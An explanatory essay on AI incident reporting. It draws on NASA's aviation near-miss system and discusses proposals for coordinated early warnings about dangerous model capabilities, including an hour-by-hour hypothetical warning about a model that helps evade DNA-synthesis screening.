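In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA knows about aviation but doesn't regulate pilots. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still works roughly like this:

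1. A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call her to ask questions.
3. NASA removes her name and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form that identified her. She keeps this as proof that she reported.
4. If the report reveals a danger to others, NASA alerts the FAA and the industry. It can't order anyone to act.

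The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish pilots. If it learns about a pilot's mistake in another way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension, provided that the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot sent her report within ten days, and the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. The law also requires airlines to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Aviation therefore sends compulsory reports of serious events and protected reports of ordinary mistakes to different organisations.

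It is hard to establish that the system greatly reduced deaths in US aviation, a claim mentioned in *AI incident reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum. After the TWA crash, regulators also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and those would have prevented deaths even without any reports. The stronger evidence for the system is that pilots have kept using it for half a century.

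An AI version would need some changes. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but a report about an unreleased model with unusual abilities might have come from only three or four companies. The pilot is protecting her licence, while an AI company would want protection from regulators, customers and victims. The FAA's promise doesn't prevent victims from suing an airline, and there are good reasons not to give AI companies that protection. The ten-day limit would be worth copying, because a company that waited would lose its immunity.

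NIST might collect reports from AI developers as NASA does for aviation safety, since it has experts who test models and no power to punish developers. In California, by contrast, the attorney general enforces SB 53 and can also pass incident reports to other parts of government. A company that sees the same office suing OpenAI may send the shortest report the law allows.

### Proposals for an early warning

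Most of these systems start after something has gone wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes that warnings begin earlier, when someone discovers that a model has an ability that could threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has misused it.

The proposal has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of the ability to a coordinator. The coordinator decides which reports matter and sends them to defenders, who can analyse the danger and respond to it. For example, if a model became good at attacking a particular kind of industrial equipment, the defenders might include the manufacturer and the government agency responsible for power stations. Reports to the coordinator could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes widely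 available.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would have developers inform industry and civil society as well as the government. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) gives the government a larger role. It compares frontier AI to civilian nuclear power and aviation, and would legally require companies to notify a government agency of incidents involving models they have released. The agency would then help change the company's safety procedures. This would give the agency the power to insist on fixes, but a company might be less candid with an agency that could rewrite its procedures.

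An early-warning coordinator would have to accept uncertain evidence. A tester may believe that a model can help make a weapon when the model's instructions would fail in a laboratory. Waiting for proof would leave defenders less time to prepare, but they would stop reading the warnings if the coordinator forwarded every report. The coordinator would need its own experts to assess reports, and a way to tell recipients that a warning was provisional or wrong.

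### One warning, hour by hour

Suppose that on a Monday morning a tester at Company A finds that its public model can redesign the DNA sequence of a dangerous toxin so that suppliers' screening software no longer recognises it. Company A searches its records and discovers that one customer received a similar answer nine days ago. Here is how a warning might travel, with invented deadlines:

| Deadline | Step | Who does it now? |
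|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Block these answers and save the records | Company A |
| 4 hours | Send a coordinator a short notice of what the model can do and whether anyone has used it | **Nobody receives such notices from all developers** |
| 8 hours | Give the police the customer's identity and messages | Company A can call the FBI |
| 8 hours | Have an independent biologist check the claim and rate its urgency | **No known round-the-clock service** |
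| 12 hours | Give DNA suppliers a way to search recent orders for the redesigned sequence | **No body links AI developers to DNA suppliers** |
| 24 hours | Give every developer of a comparable model a test to run | The Frontier Model Forum could reach its six members; **nobody reaches the rest** |
| 48 hours | Collect replies saying whose models or orders are affected | **Nobody** |
| 72 hours | Chase recipients who haven't replied and warn other governments | **Nobody** |
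| 14 days | Tell every recipient that the danger is over or the warning was wrong | **Nobody** |

Each recipient needs different information. The police need to know who the customer is, and can ask suppliers whether he has ordered anything. Suppliers need to recognise the sequence, but don't need to know how he persuaded the model to design it. Other developers need only the test. Company A could send all of this itself, but its staff would have to work out whom to contact and what each recipient could safely see while also dealing with the emergency.

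A coordinator would also make the contacts easier to maintain. If ten developers each needed an emergency number for the other nine and for 40 DNA suppliers, they would have to keep a total of 490 entries up to date. With a coordinator, each of the 50 organisations would need only one number. But a single failure at the coordinator, such as an unanswered telephone, could stop every warning, so the coordinator would need a deputy and regular drills.

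The compulsory systems would help very little in this case. Nobody has been hurt, so Company A probably wouldn't have to send California or New York an incident report. The EU's AI Office might learn about the danger from an update to Company A's risk assessment, but such an update isn't an urgent warning. Gold Eagle might accept the weakness in the suppliers' screening software as a flaw that AI discovered, but it would have nowhere to send the customer's name or the test for other models.

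Even a law that required Company A to report within 24 hours would cover only the second row of the table. Someone at the government office would still have to understand the report that evening and know which DNA supplier to call.
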